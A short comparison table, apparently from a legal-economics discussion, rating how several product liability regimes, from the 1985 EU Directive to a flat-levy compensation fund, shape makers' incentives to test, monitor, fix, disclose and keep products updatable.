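| Rule | Test before sale | Monitor after sale | Send fixes | Disclose dangers | Keep the ability to update |
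|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability settled at sale, with both defenses (1985 Directive) | Strong for discoverable dangers | Weak | Weak for dangers discovered later | Weak | Little effect |
| Control rule (revised Directive) | Strong, though cheap fixes reduce it | Strong, unless the maker can avoid collecting data | Strong | Weak, because a silent fix costs less | Mixed; giving up control can pay |
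| Duty to warn after sale (many US states) | Moderate | Strong only if the duty covers dangers the maker should have known about | Weak, because a warning is enough | Strong | Mixed; being able to reach owners strengthens the duty |
| Negligence duty to fix after sale | Moderate | Strong only if the duty covers dangers the maker should have known about | Strong | Moderate | Mixed; a maker that can't send a fix may owe none |
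| Strict liability without the development-risk defense | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak, because a silent fix costs less | Strong |
| Compensation fund with the same levy for every maker | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate, because a disclosure brings no lawsuits | Little effect |
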